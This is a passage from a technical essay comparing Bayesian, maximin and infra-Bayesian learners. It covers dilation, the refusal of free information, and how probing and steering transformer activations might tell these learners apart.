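The trick also requires that a wrong guess have some chance of being revealed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts 10 in the larger one only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller one behind on seeing the 10. An agent with that policy could still face a predictor that wrongly expects it to take both. The larger box is then empty, so the agent never gets to show that the guess was wrong, and it collects at most 1. Its worst case is no better than that of an agent that always takes both boxes. The trick works again if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, because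 the agent then has a chance to show that the guess was wrong.

Manish Aryal and colleagues tested Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The payoffs were again 10 and 1. The agent chose a probability p of taking only the opaque box, and a predictor with accuracy α read that policy. It predicted one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a perfect predictor matched the agent's own probability and a random one always used 1/2. The average reward works out as

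11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The last term changes sign at α = 0.55. The agent should always take one box if the predictor's accuracy is above that value, and always take both if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. With a perfect predictor, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 1. With a random predictor, taking one box earns 5 and taking both earns 6. In simulations over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the best policy.

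Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and let its beliefs depend directly on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and didn't need the Nirvana trick. A Bayesian who compared whole policies with the same formula would make the same choices. The agent earns more than a follower of causal decision theory, who takes both boxes, reasoning that her choice can't change what is already inside them. But the two disagree about how to evaluate a choice that somebody has predicted, which is a separate question from whether to hold a credal set.

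## Conditioning, dilation and the refusal of information

A Bayesian's forecast for an event may rise or fall when she observes something, but she can't expect it to fall whatever she sees, because her current forecast is the average of the forecasts she may hold afterwards. A credal-set learner's range of probabilities, however, can widen whatever the learner sees. Statisticians call this dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, say that an observation dilates an event A if, for every possible result x,

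low(A | x) < low(A) ≤ high(A) < high(A | x),

where low and high are the smallest and largest probabilities that the members of the set give, and the learner has updated the set by pointwise conditioning.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

Peter Walley's standard example involves two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to always differing from it. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) write out the credal set in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*. Every member gives each toss a 1/2 chance of heads, and the probability p of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability of a second head is 2p after a first head and 1 − 2p after a first tail. So the learner's probability of heads on the second toss goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1], whichever way the first toss lands.

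A Bayesian can reproduce the same spread with a hidden variable that has two values, "same" and "opposite". Every member of Walley's set is a weighted average of these two hypotheses, with weight 2p on "same". Before the first toss, both hypotheses give heads a probability of 1/2 on the second. After a head, "same" gives heads a probability of 1 and "opposite" gives it 0, and after a tail these are reversed. The range of her component forecasts therefore widens exactly as the credal set's range does. The hypotheses' weights don't change, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. If the weights are equal, her own forecast stays at 1/2.

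A Bayesian with a fixed prior cannot always match the choices of a maximin learner that conditions pointwise. Suppose we offer each learner a choice between a sure 2/5 and a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, both value the bet at 1/2 and choose it. After the first toss, the maximin learner values the bet at 0 and takes the sure payment, whichever way the toss landed. If the Bayesian gives "same" a weight of w, she forecasts heads with probability w after a head and 1 − w after a tail. These sum to 1, so they can't both be below 2/5, and she keeps the bet after at least one of the two results.

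Dilation can occur only if at least one member of the credal set treats the event and the observation as dependent. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that when dilation occurs, the members giving the event its lowest probability after a result must treat the two as negatively correlated, and those giving it the highest must treat them as positively correlated. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed conditions meant to hold exactly when dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that they don't always do so.

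Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that the opposite of dilation, where an event's range narrows whatever the result, can't happen under pointwise conditioning if the experiment has finitely many results. Some member of the credal set gives the event its lowest probability. That probability is an average of the same member's probabilities after each result, so at least one of those must be as low or lower. The range can still stay the same after every result, as it does in belief inertia.

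### Paying not to look

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives an example in which dilation makes information seem harmful. An agent has to guess a hidden digit Y, which is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it guesses wrong. It knows Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It can first see another digit, X, but knows nothing about how X is related to Y. Its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y that gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3.

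If the agent chooses a plan before seeing X, the plan with the lowest worst-case expected loss is to guess 1 every time. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every member of the set. No plan can guarantee less, because X and Y are independent under some member of the set, and X then doesn't help predict Y.

Suppose the agent sees X = 0 and conditions pointwise. Given X = 0, Y is always 0 under some members and always 1 under others. The probability that Y = 1 can now be anything from 0 to 1, so either guess has a worst-case loss of 1. Tossing a private coin to choose the guess has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever Y is, so the agent does that. It would do the same after seeing X = 1.

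The agent can work out beforehand that it will lose 1/3 on average if it doesn't look at X and 1/2 if it does. It would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 1/6 to avoid seeing X, even if seeing it were free.

An ordinary Bayesian would never do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower her expected utility. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one act for all the results, and if she looks, she can choose a different act for each. The two expected utilities satisfy

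Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k),

because choosing the best act separately for each result does at least as well as using one act throughout. Looking has a strictly higher value if some result could lead her to an act that is better for that result than the one she would have chosen without looking.

For example, one urn holds 8 black and 2 white balls, and another holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bettor can bet that a ball drawn from it will be black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she doesn't know which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected value of 1. If she finds out first, she can bet only when it is the first urn, where the bet is worth 2.2, so the information raises her overall expectation to 1.1.

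The theorem requires the information to be free, meaning that looking must not change her options or their payoffs. It also requires her to update by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele point out that hearing who committed the murder in a detective novel isn't free for somebody about to read it, because it spoils the book.

They then change the urns to produce dilation. The two urns now hold 10 black and 10 white balls between them, with 10 balls in each, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. Before the learner knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is still worth 1. Once it knows, the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. A maximin learner that conditions pointwise then refuses the bet and gets 0, so it would pay almost 1 not to be told which urn was selected.

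Their explanation treats the credal set as a committee. Mrs. Black thinks all the black balls are in the first urn, and Mr. White thinks they are all in the second. Each would like to know which urn the coin selected if they could then decide alone. By Good's theorem, this is true of anyone with a single distribution. But both know that one of them will object to the bet whichever urn it is (Mr. White if it is the first, Mrs. Black if it is the second), and that under maximin one objection is enough to block it. They therefore both agree to pay not to learn which urn was selected.

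A maximin learner can refuse information even when nothing dilates. Suppose it has to choose between Ellsberg's bets on black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, and can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets are certain to win, so this isn't dilation. If the ball isn't yellow, the choice is between red, with a lowest probability of 1/3, and black, with a lowest probability of 0. A learner that can't randomise chooses red. So if it looks, it wins only if the ball is red or yellow, which has a lowest probability of 1/3. If it doesn't look, it can bet on black-or-yellow and win with probability 2/3. It would therefore give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid being told.

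Bradley and Steele trace the general pattern to a 1988 argument by Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but reverses that preference when some event would replace either option with C. We can then construct a problem in which that person pays not to learn whether the event has happened.

### A bookie who moves before or after the look

Grünwald and Halpern explain the agent's change of plan with two games against a bookie, who gains whatever the agent loses. In the first game, the bookie chooses a member of the credal set before anyone sees X. In the second, he chooses it after he and the agent have both seen X.

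They prove that the agent's equilibrium strategy in the first game is the best plan made in advance, which here is to guess 1 every time. In the second game, the equilibrium strategy is to condition pointwise and then minimise the worst-case loss, which here means tossing the private coin. Each strategy is consistent if the agent follows it throughout. The agent becomes inconsistent by planning for the first game and then playing the second. Looking can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookie gets the same information and may be able to use it better.

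A Bayesian who believes in such a bookie would also refuse to look. Suppose she thinks Y is 1 with probability 2/3 if she doesn't look at X, but that looking alerts an adversary, who then makes Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. Looking would raise her expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2, so she too would pay up to 1/6 to avoid it. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because she thinks looking affects Y.

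An experimenter who wants to rule this out has to make looking private. The experimenter could write X and Y on two cards, seal them in envelopes before the learner decides whether to open the first, and make sure that nobody else can see whether it does. This doesn't rule out an adversary who read the learner's policy before the envelopes were sealed, but we can test for one by sometimes paying the learner enough to look. The Bayesian who believes in this adversary expects Y to be 1 in half of those rounds, whereas the credal-set learner expects two thirds. If Y is 1 in 60 rounds out of 90, the record favors two thirds over one half by about 160 to 1. The credal-set learner expected this record, and it may still refuse to look in the next round.

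The bookie gains nothing by waiting if the credal set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution we can form by combining one member's probabilities of X with conditional probabilities of Y given X from any members, possibly a different one for each value of X. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the general form of this condition in 2003.

The set in the guessing example isn't rectangular. Under one member, Y is always 0 when X is 0, and under another, Y is always 0 when X is 1. Combining these conditionals gives a distribution in which Y is never 1, although every member gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. Walley's set isn't rectangular either. If we take "opposite" after a first head and "same" after a first tail, the second toss always lands tails.

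Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a credal set is rectangular, any choice that is best after pointwise conditioning also belongs to a best plan made in advance. The agent then has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the result. A rectangular set also can't dilate, because the lowest probability it gives an event is an average of the event's lowest probabilities after each result, so those can't all be lower than the original.

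We could make any set rectangular by adding the missing distributions, but that throws away knowledge. In the guessing example, we would have to add every joint distribution of X and Y, so the agent would no longer know that Y is usually 1. It would toss its private coin from the start and lose 1/2 whether it looked or not, so it would no longer have a reason to refuse information.

The running example is rectangular if the interval means that the coin's chance of heads can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 on each toss, whatever happened before. The set spanned by the two fixed-chance laws isn't rectangular, because it contains no law with the low chance on the first toss and the high chance on the second. A learner with that set doesn't pay to avoid seeing tosses, but it may undervalue seeing them.

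Suppose a learner has to guess the second toss and can see the first one beforehand. Guessing that the two will match is right with probability 5/8 under both laws, compared with 1/2 for guessing by a private coin flip. A Bayesian who gives the laws equal weight would therefore pay up to 1/8 to see the first toss, and so would a maximin learner that plans in advance. But a learner that conditions pointwise keeps its full interval and still guesses by private coin flip, so it would pay nothing, however many earlier tosses it could see.

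Grünwald and Halpern also show that the best plan may be neither to condition pointwise nor to ignore the observation. They use the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, and the contestant can then switch to the remaining door. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either other door, and the contestant doesn't know how he chooses. The probability that the car is behind door 1 therefore goes from 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2], whichever door he opens.

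The best worst-case plan is to always switch, which wins with probability 2/3, and it remains the best plan if switching carries a tiny fee. But after pointwise conditioning, the worst case for switching is that the two remaining doors are equally likely, and the fee then makes staying slightly better. The worst case for staying is that the car is certainly behind the other door. The contestant compromises by switching a little less than half the time, and wins with a probability of about 1/2. That is still better than the 1/3 chance of winning if the host had opened no door. So dilation doesn't always lead to a refusal of information, though here it leads the contestant to waste part of a useful clue.

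### An update that keeps the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal by changing the update rule and leaving the credal set as it is. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains, the agent represents each member of the set as an a-measure (short for "affine measure"). This consists of a probability distribution μ, multiplied by a scale λ, and an offset b. It gives a payoff f the value

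λ E_μ[f] + b.

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of the distribution in which L happens. It also adds to b whatever its plan would have earned, under that same distribution, in the cases where L doesn't happen:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ E_μ[g outside L]),

where g is the payoff from the plan. The agent then shifts and rescales all the values so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change their order. It still chooses by the lowest value in the set. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, though they described beliefs as rankings of actions and didn't use a-measures.

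If the set has only one member, this update is Bayes' rule. The offset adds the same amount to every option, and the shift removes it. The rescaling then divides by the probability of L, which leaves the ordinary conditional expectation.

In the guessing example, suppose a correct guess pays 1, and the agent plans to guess 1 every time and sees X = 0. Because the update is linear, we only have to follow the four extreme points of the credal set. The table shows the value of each choice before rescaling.

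| Chance that X = 0 and Y = 1 | Chance that X = 0 and Y = 0 | Offset | Guess 1 | Guess 0 | Private coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | | | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Guessing 1 still has a lowest value of 2/3, while tossing the private coin has only 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The private coin was the better choice under pointwise conditioning because of members such as the third, in which Y is never 1 when X is 0. But under that member, Y is always 1 when X is 1, so the agent's plan would have done very well if X had been 1. The offset accounts for this, which keeps the third member from being the worst case.

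The same holds in every problem of this kind. The value of a choice after the update, before rescaling, is the original lower expectation of a complete plan that makes this choice if L happens and follows the old plan otherwise. So if a different choice looked better after the update, the original plan couldn't have been the best one. The agent also has no reason to pay to avoid looking, because it can always choose a plan that ignores what it sees.

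An infra-Bayesian agent therefore passes the test that a maximin learner with pointwise conditioning fails. But its rule can be detected in another way, because its choice after an observation can depend on the payoff it would have received if the observation had been different.

Suppose an experimenter guesses for the agent when X is 1, and the agent guesses only when X is 0. The agent knows in advance what the experimenter's guess will be, and that guess is void if X is 0. The agent then guesses 1 if the experimenter would have guessed 1, as in the table, and 0 if the experimenter would have guessed 0. Guessing 0 every time is right with probability 1/3 under every member. If the agent instead guessed 1 when the experimenter's guess was 0, the combined plan could be wrong every time, because X and Y might always be equal.

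A Bayesian with a fixed prior would make the same guess in both cases unless she thought the two digits equally likely given that X was 0. We can rule out that explanation by paying 0.9 for correctly guessing the digit the experimenter would have guessed and 1 for correctly guessing the other. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't change its guesses, and no single probability is now consistent with both. A maximin learner that conditions pointwise chooses almost at random in both cases. A Bayesian who expected an adversary to read her plan could still choose as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

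The update also determines how to change the weights on whole credal sets, which Bayes' rule does not determine. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is somewhere in [1/4, 3/4], and then sees a head. The formula multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference between the values, under that hypothesis, of a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0 after the head, and then rescales the weights. If the agent would have earned nothing on tails, that difference is the lowest probability of heads. This is 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/4 for the interval, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent would have earned 1 on tails, the difference is the highest probability of heads. This is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 3/4 for the interval, so the weights become 2/5 and 3/5.

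So the same observation of heads can favour either hypothesis, depending on what the agent had at stake on tails. This makes it hard to interpret the weights as degrees of belief. It fits better with Kosoy's other reading, in which the weights express how much the agent minds doing badly under each hypothesis.

### Whether dilation is a defect

Philosophers disagree about whether dilation counts against credal sets. Much of the debate concerns two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias. Somebody tosses both out of sight and reports only whether they match. Suppose the second coin is our coin, whose chance of heads β is between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes β after a report of "match" and 1 − β after a report of "no match". Either report therefore widens the learner's probability of heads on the fair coin from 1/2 to [1/4, 3/4].

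According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Roger White considers a case like this a decisive counterexample to imprecise probabilities. He argues that the report shouldn't change the learner's opinion of the fair coin, because it compares that coin with one the learner knows almost nothing about. James Joyce replies that the report is highly relevant to the fair coin, because the learner could treat the two as independent only by assuming that β is exactly 1/2, and nothing justifies that assumption.

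A Bayesian with a symmetric prior over β partly agrees with both White and Joyce. Her forecast for the fair coin stays at 1/2, as White thinks it should, but her component forecasts spread out to 1/4 and 3/4. The report also changes how she would react to further evidence. Learning that β is 3/4 would not have changed her forecast for the fair coin before the report, but after she hears "match" it would raise that forecast to 3/4. This supports Joyce's claim that the report is relevant, but it doesn't show that she should now value a bet on the fair coin at only 1/4.

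Pedersen and Wheeler think that Joyce and White are each half right, and that they disagree because several kinds of independence are being confused. With a single distribution, two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. With a credal set, learning about one event may leave the range for the other unchanged even though the two are dependent under some members. This irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. They argue that in a consistent model the fair coin and the report can be dependent, as Joyce says, while the report leaves the estimate for the fair coin unchanged, as White says. They don't insist that this is the right model of the two coins, but they argue that somebody who knows a report is irrelevant should build that knowledge into the credal set, and that dilation that results from leaving it out is a modelling mistake.

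Grünwald and Halpern propose a different standard, calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which she announces a 10% chance of rain. They extend this idea to sets. If a learner announces the same set after several different observations, that set should match what it originally believed about those cases taken together. Pointwise conditioning fails this test in the guessing example because the learner announces [0, 1] after both values of X, although it knows that Y is 1 in two thirds of all cases. A learner that ignores X and always announces 2/3 passes. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for any convex set, the possible observations can be grouped so that conditioning only on the group is calibrated and no calibrated rule gives narrower answers. If the set is also rectangular, the learner can condition on the exact observation.

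Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but that policy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two other remedies: changing the update rule and excluding credal sets that dilate. In their paper on free evidence, they say that dilation is not a good reason to give up pointwise conditioning, and they criticize maximin instead.

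They recommend Walley's permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another option is better under every member of the set. In their urn example, this rule permits a learner that has been told which urn it is to take the bet or refuse it. For Mrs. Black, the value of being told could be −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does with each urn. If she pays a small fee to avoid being told, the bet is worth slightly less than 1. Neither being told nor paying to avoid it is clearly better, so the rule permits both.

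Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits a learner to accept free information. Mrs. Black's best choices are always among those that the committee might make, and by Good's theorem they are worth at least as much to her as not looking. The same is true of every other member. Bradley and Steele conclude that rationality never requires anyone to refuse free information but sometimes permits refusal. Bayesians satisfy a stronger principle, that one should always put off a final decision if one can first learn the result of a relevant experiment for free. Pedersen and Wheeler call this Good's principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*.

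A learner that follows the permissive rule might accept every free observation it is offered, as a Bayesian would. So even a learner whose probability intervals dilate may never pay to avoid information.

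## What the inside of a trained network could show

So far, the observer has seen only what a learner announces or chooses. If the learner is a neural network, the observer can also record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and change them to see how the output responds. This can distinguish the learners only if they have to compute different things.

### What each learner has to keep track of

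Suppose the credal set has finitely many extreme points P_1, …, P_k, and the record so far has positive probability under each. L_i is the probability of that record under P_i, and e_i is the expected payoff of a bet under P_i, given the record. If the bet pays 1 on heads, e_i is a component forecast.

A Bayesian mixture with prior weights w_i values the bet at

Σ_i w_i L_i e_i / Σ_i w_i L_i.

Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same number changes nothing, so the mixture needs only their ratios.

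A maximin learner that conditions pointwise values the bet at min_i e_i. The likelihoods do not affect this value because of belief inertia, which means that the set still contains every weighting of the extreme points after the update.

An infra-Bayesian learner ranks bets by

min_i (L_i e_i + b_i),

where b_i is what its plan would have earned under P_i if the record had been different. (In an a-measure, L_i is the scale and b_i is the offset.) The ranking survives if we add a constant to every value or multiply them all by a positive number. But the likelihoods and offsets have to be on the same scale, because halving the likelihoods alone can change the choice.

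| Learner | What it needs besides the component forecasts | Count for two extreme points |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | k − 1 likelihood ratios | 1 |
| Maximin with pointwise conditioning | Nothing | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian | k likelihoods and k offsets, up to a common scale and shift | 2 |

Suppose the set is spanned by the fixed chances 1/4 and 3/4 of heads. Observing 8 heads in 10 tosses gives a likelihood ratio of 729 to 1 in favor of 3/4. The mixture with equal prior weights then values the bet on heads at 0.749, and the pointwise learner values it at 0.25.

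The infra-Bayesian's choice depends on its offsets, even when the component forecasts and the likelihoods are the same. Suppose it has to guess the next toss and scores 1 if it is right. If its plan for every possible record was to guess the side that had come up more often, it now guesses heads. But if it can score only when the first ten tosses produce exactly this record, its offsets are zero and it guesses tails. The record is 729 times less likely under the low chance, so the agent would almost never score if the chance were low. That makes the low chance the worst case, and guessing tails does best under it.

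An investigator who found 1/4, 3/4 and 729 in a network's activations could therefore calculate both the mixture's answer and the pointwise learner's, but would not know which one the network would give. Finding the ratio, 729, would not rule out the pointwise learner. That learner does not always need the ratio, but it does if its set allows only weights between 1/10 and 9/10 on the high chance, because the set's extreme points are then themselves mixtures, and calculating their forecasts requires the ratio. To tell the two learners apart, the investigator would need to find out how the network combines these numbers.

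### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers have looked for such quantities in transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They usually test with data from a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The coin considered earlier, whose chance of heads switches between 1/4 and 3/4 on one toss in ten, is a simple example. To forecast the tosses, a predictor needs a belief state, its posterior over the hidden states.

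The current belief η is a row of probabilities, and the matrix T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x and moving from one state to another. The new belief is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. If the two chances of the switching coin start out equally likely, a head gives ηT(x) = (0.15, 0.35), which rescales to (0.3, 0.7). The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.6.

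In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict symbols from a system with three hidden states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal predictor can reach in this system form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The 64 numbers at the last layer contained a two-dimensional picture of the fractal.

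The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data still produced it when tested on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone couldn't have produced the fractal.

In another system, many of the 36 possible belief states led to the same forecast for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from all its layers to see the differences. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). Such a network contains information that can't be recovered from its next forecast alone.

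A belief state is a list of mixture weights, so these results suggest that networks trained to predict keep track of likelihood ratios, though they may also simplify them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent systems into a single stream of 432 symbols. A joint belief about all five systems would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only ten. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, and the beliefs about different systems occupied nearly perpendicular directions.

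The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An ideal predictor can't tell which symbols are genuine, so its beliefs about the five systems become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each system loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and added more only later, or hardly at all if the noise was low. So a network can depart from exact Bayesian forecasts simply because it doesn't represent these correlations.

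That kind of simplification could look like a credal set. Suppose a network stores a 1/2 chance of heads for each of two tosses and nothing about how they are related. With the same stored numbers, it might multiply the two chances and give two heads a probability of 1/4, or it might allow any relationship between the tosses, as in Walley's example of dilation, and value a bet on two heads at 0.

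### A decoded adversary need not be unique

A Bayesian can imitate a maximin learner by believing in an adversary who responds to her. If a network did this, we might hope to find inside it a separate belief about the adversary. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint record of two interacting processes and looked for separate beliefs of this kind. Each process receives the other's latest symbol, emits one of its own and updates a hidden memory.

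They proved that if a predictor's beliefs about the two processes start out independent, they stay independent, because the predictor sees every symbol that passes between the processes. The predictor can therefore update each belief separately. In the main experiment, one process had three hidden states. The other had two, and the predictor also had to track which of two symbols that process had sent, giving four combinations. A joint belief about both processes varies in 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 dimensions, compared with 2 + 3 = 5 for separate beliefs.

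After training, a linear regression recovered both beliefs from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. That accuracy may not all come from training. In a version with the two processes' roles swapped, the same regression reached an R² of at least 0.83 on an untrained network. The records were only eight steps long, and even a random network preserves much of such a short input.

Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. At each step, the probability of a pair of symbols is the probability of one symbol given the past, multiplied by the probability of the other given the past and that symbol. Each factor defines one agent, and either symbol can come first.

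Suppose a network learns from records in which someone bets on heads or tails at random and loses three times in four. In one description of these records, the bet comes first, and an adversary sees it and gives the chosen side a 1/4 chance of coming up. In another, a fair coin is tossed first, and misleading tips lead the bettor to pick the wrong side three times in four. Both descriptions give every record the same probability, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to decode an adversary from the network.

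The two descriptions differ in what would happen if an experimenter placed the bets by lottery. The chosen side would win a quarter of the time against the adversary and half the time with the fair coin. But the training records contain no such bets, so predicting them perfectly doesn't require a network to represent one description rather than the other. Ehrlich and colleagues say it is an open question which description a network favours when several are possible.

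The adversary's moves might also be hidden, for example if he sets the coin's chance without announcing it. The two beliefs then usually stop being independent. In an experiment with two five-state processes, eight dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the ideal beliefs when the predictor saw both processes' symbols, but about 22 were needed when it saw only one's. The dimensionality of the networks' activations also rose, from an average of 16 to 27 or 28. A network could therefore model a hidden adversary correctly without having a separate part that represents him.

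### Changing the weights

A regression can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues edited its activations, replacing the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence and leaving the belief about the other process unchanged. They then compared the network's output with what Bayes' rule predicts for the new pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and that prediction.

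They also moved the belief only part of the way, and the outputs followed the Bayesian predictions for the intermediate beliefs. Halfway along, the network's output was 16 to 56 times closer to the intermediate prediction than to the prediction for either end. We would expect this from a network that averages, because each forecast is linear in the weights.

The same method could test for worst-case reasoning. Suppose a learner has seen one head and has to guess the next toss, earning 1 if it is right. The chance is fixed at 1/4 or 3/4, so the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of the high chance. We then multiply the stored likelihood of the high chance by a factor c. A mixture with equal prior weights now forecasts heads with probability

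(9c + 1)/(12c + 4),

which changes smoothly from 1/4 to 3/4 as c increases. A maximin learner that conditions pointwise doesn't respond, because it doesn't use the likelihood.

For the infra-Bayesian, suppose the plan was to guess that the second toss would match the first. Its offsets are then 1/16 under the high chance and 9/16 under the low one. If it guesses heads with probability q, its values after the edit are

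- (1 + 3c + 6cq)/16 under the high chance
- (12 − 2q)/16 under the low chance.

The agent chooses q to make the smaller value as large as possible. If c is at most 1, it always guesses heads. If c is between 1 and 11/3, the best q is (11 − 3c)/(6c + 2). If c is above 11/3, it always guesses tails.

| Factor c | Bayesian's forecast of heads | Bayesian's guess | Pointwise maximin | Infra-Bayesian |
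|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.42 | Tails | Private coin | Heads |
| 1 | 0.63 | Heads | Private coin | Heads |
| 2 | 0.68 | Heads | Private coin | Heads with probability 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.71 | Heads | Private coin | Tails |

So making the high chance look more likely pushes the infra-Bayesian agent towards tails, because it then expects to do well if the chance is high and protects itself against the low one. Its response has kinks at c = 1 and c = 11/3, where the worst case or the best reply to it changes.

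If the output doesn't change, the network may be a pointwise learner, or the edit may have missed its target. Changing the component forecasts would help distinguish these cases. After 8 heads in 10, raising the low forecast from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the pointwise learner's value for the bet on heads by the full 0.1, but the mixture's by only about 0.0001. Raising the high forecast from 0.75 to 0.85 raises the mixture's value by nearly 0.1 and leaves the pointwise learner's unchanged. Because the coin's component forecasts never change, a network might store them in its parameters, in which case the investigator would have to edit those.

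A network that responds smoothly to changes in its posterior weights isn't necessarily Bayesian, because an agent with smooth ambiguity aversion also has posterior weights and responds smoothly to them. A Bayesian's value for the bet on heads is a straight line when plotted against the weight on the high chance, so it is 0.5 at equal weights. For the ambiguity-averse agent described earlier, the plot is a curve, and the value at equal weights is about 0.39.

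Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did something close to the first edit on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. They asked it whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist. They also steered it by adding a vector to its activations, calculated from the average difference between two sets of examples. For N examples and a steering strength of m, their formula for the log odds of an answer that fits the persona is

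a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior odds, and the examples act like evidence. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. Because of the exponent, each new example counts for less than the one before, which wouldn't happen under Bayes' rule if the examples were independent.

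This fits a mixture, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding to one score produces the same curve. With two possible answers, a language model's probability is always an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Bigelow and colleagues assume that one hypothesis always gives the persona's answer and the other never does, and in that case the two explanations make the same predictions. The coin would distinguish them, because a mixture's forecast can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4 however strongly we push the weights, whereas adding to a score can move the forecast all the way to 0 or 1.

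The edit can also distort the result. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The activations for different means formed a curved line. When the researchers steered the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700, the output at the halfway point had the right mean, 500, but far too wide a spread. Steering along the curved line largely avoided this.

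Part of that extra spread may come from averaging. If the two original bell curves each have a standard deviation of 100, an equal mixture of them has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. An investigator could check whether the steered output has two peaks, as that mixture does.

Straight-line edits can also produce jumps. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered a language model as it answered questions about days of the week. Steering along the curve through the model's normal activations moved the probability steadily from one day to the next. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that weren't adjacent, and sometimes to unrelated words. These jumps came from the path of the edit, not from any worst-case rule.

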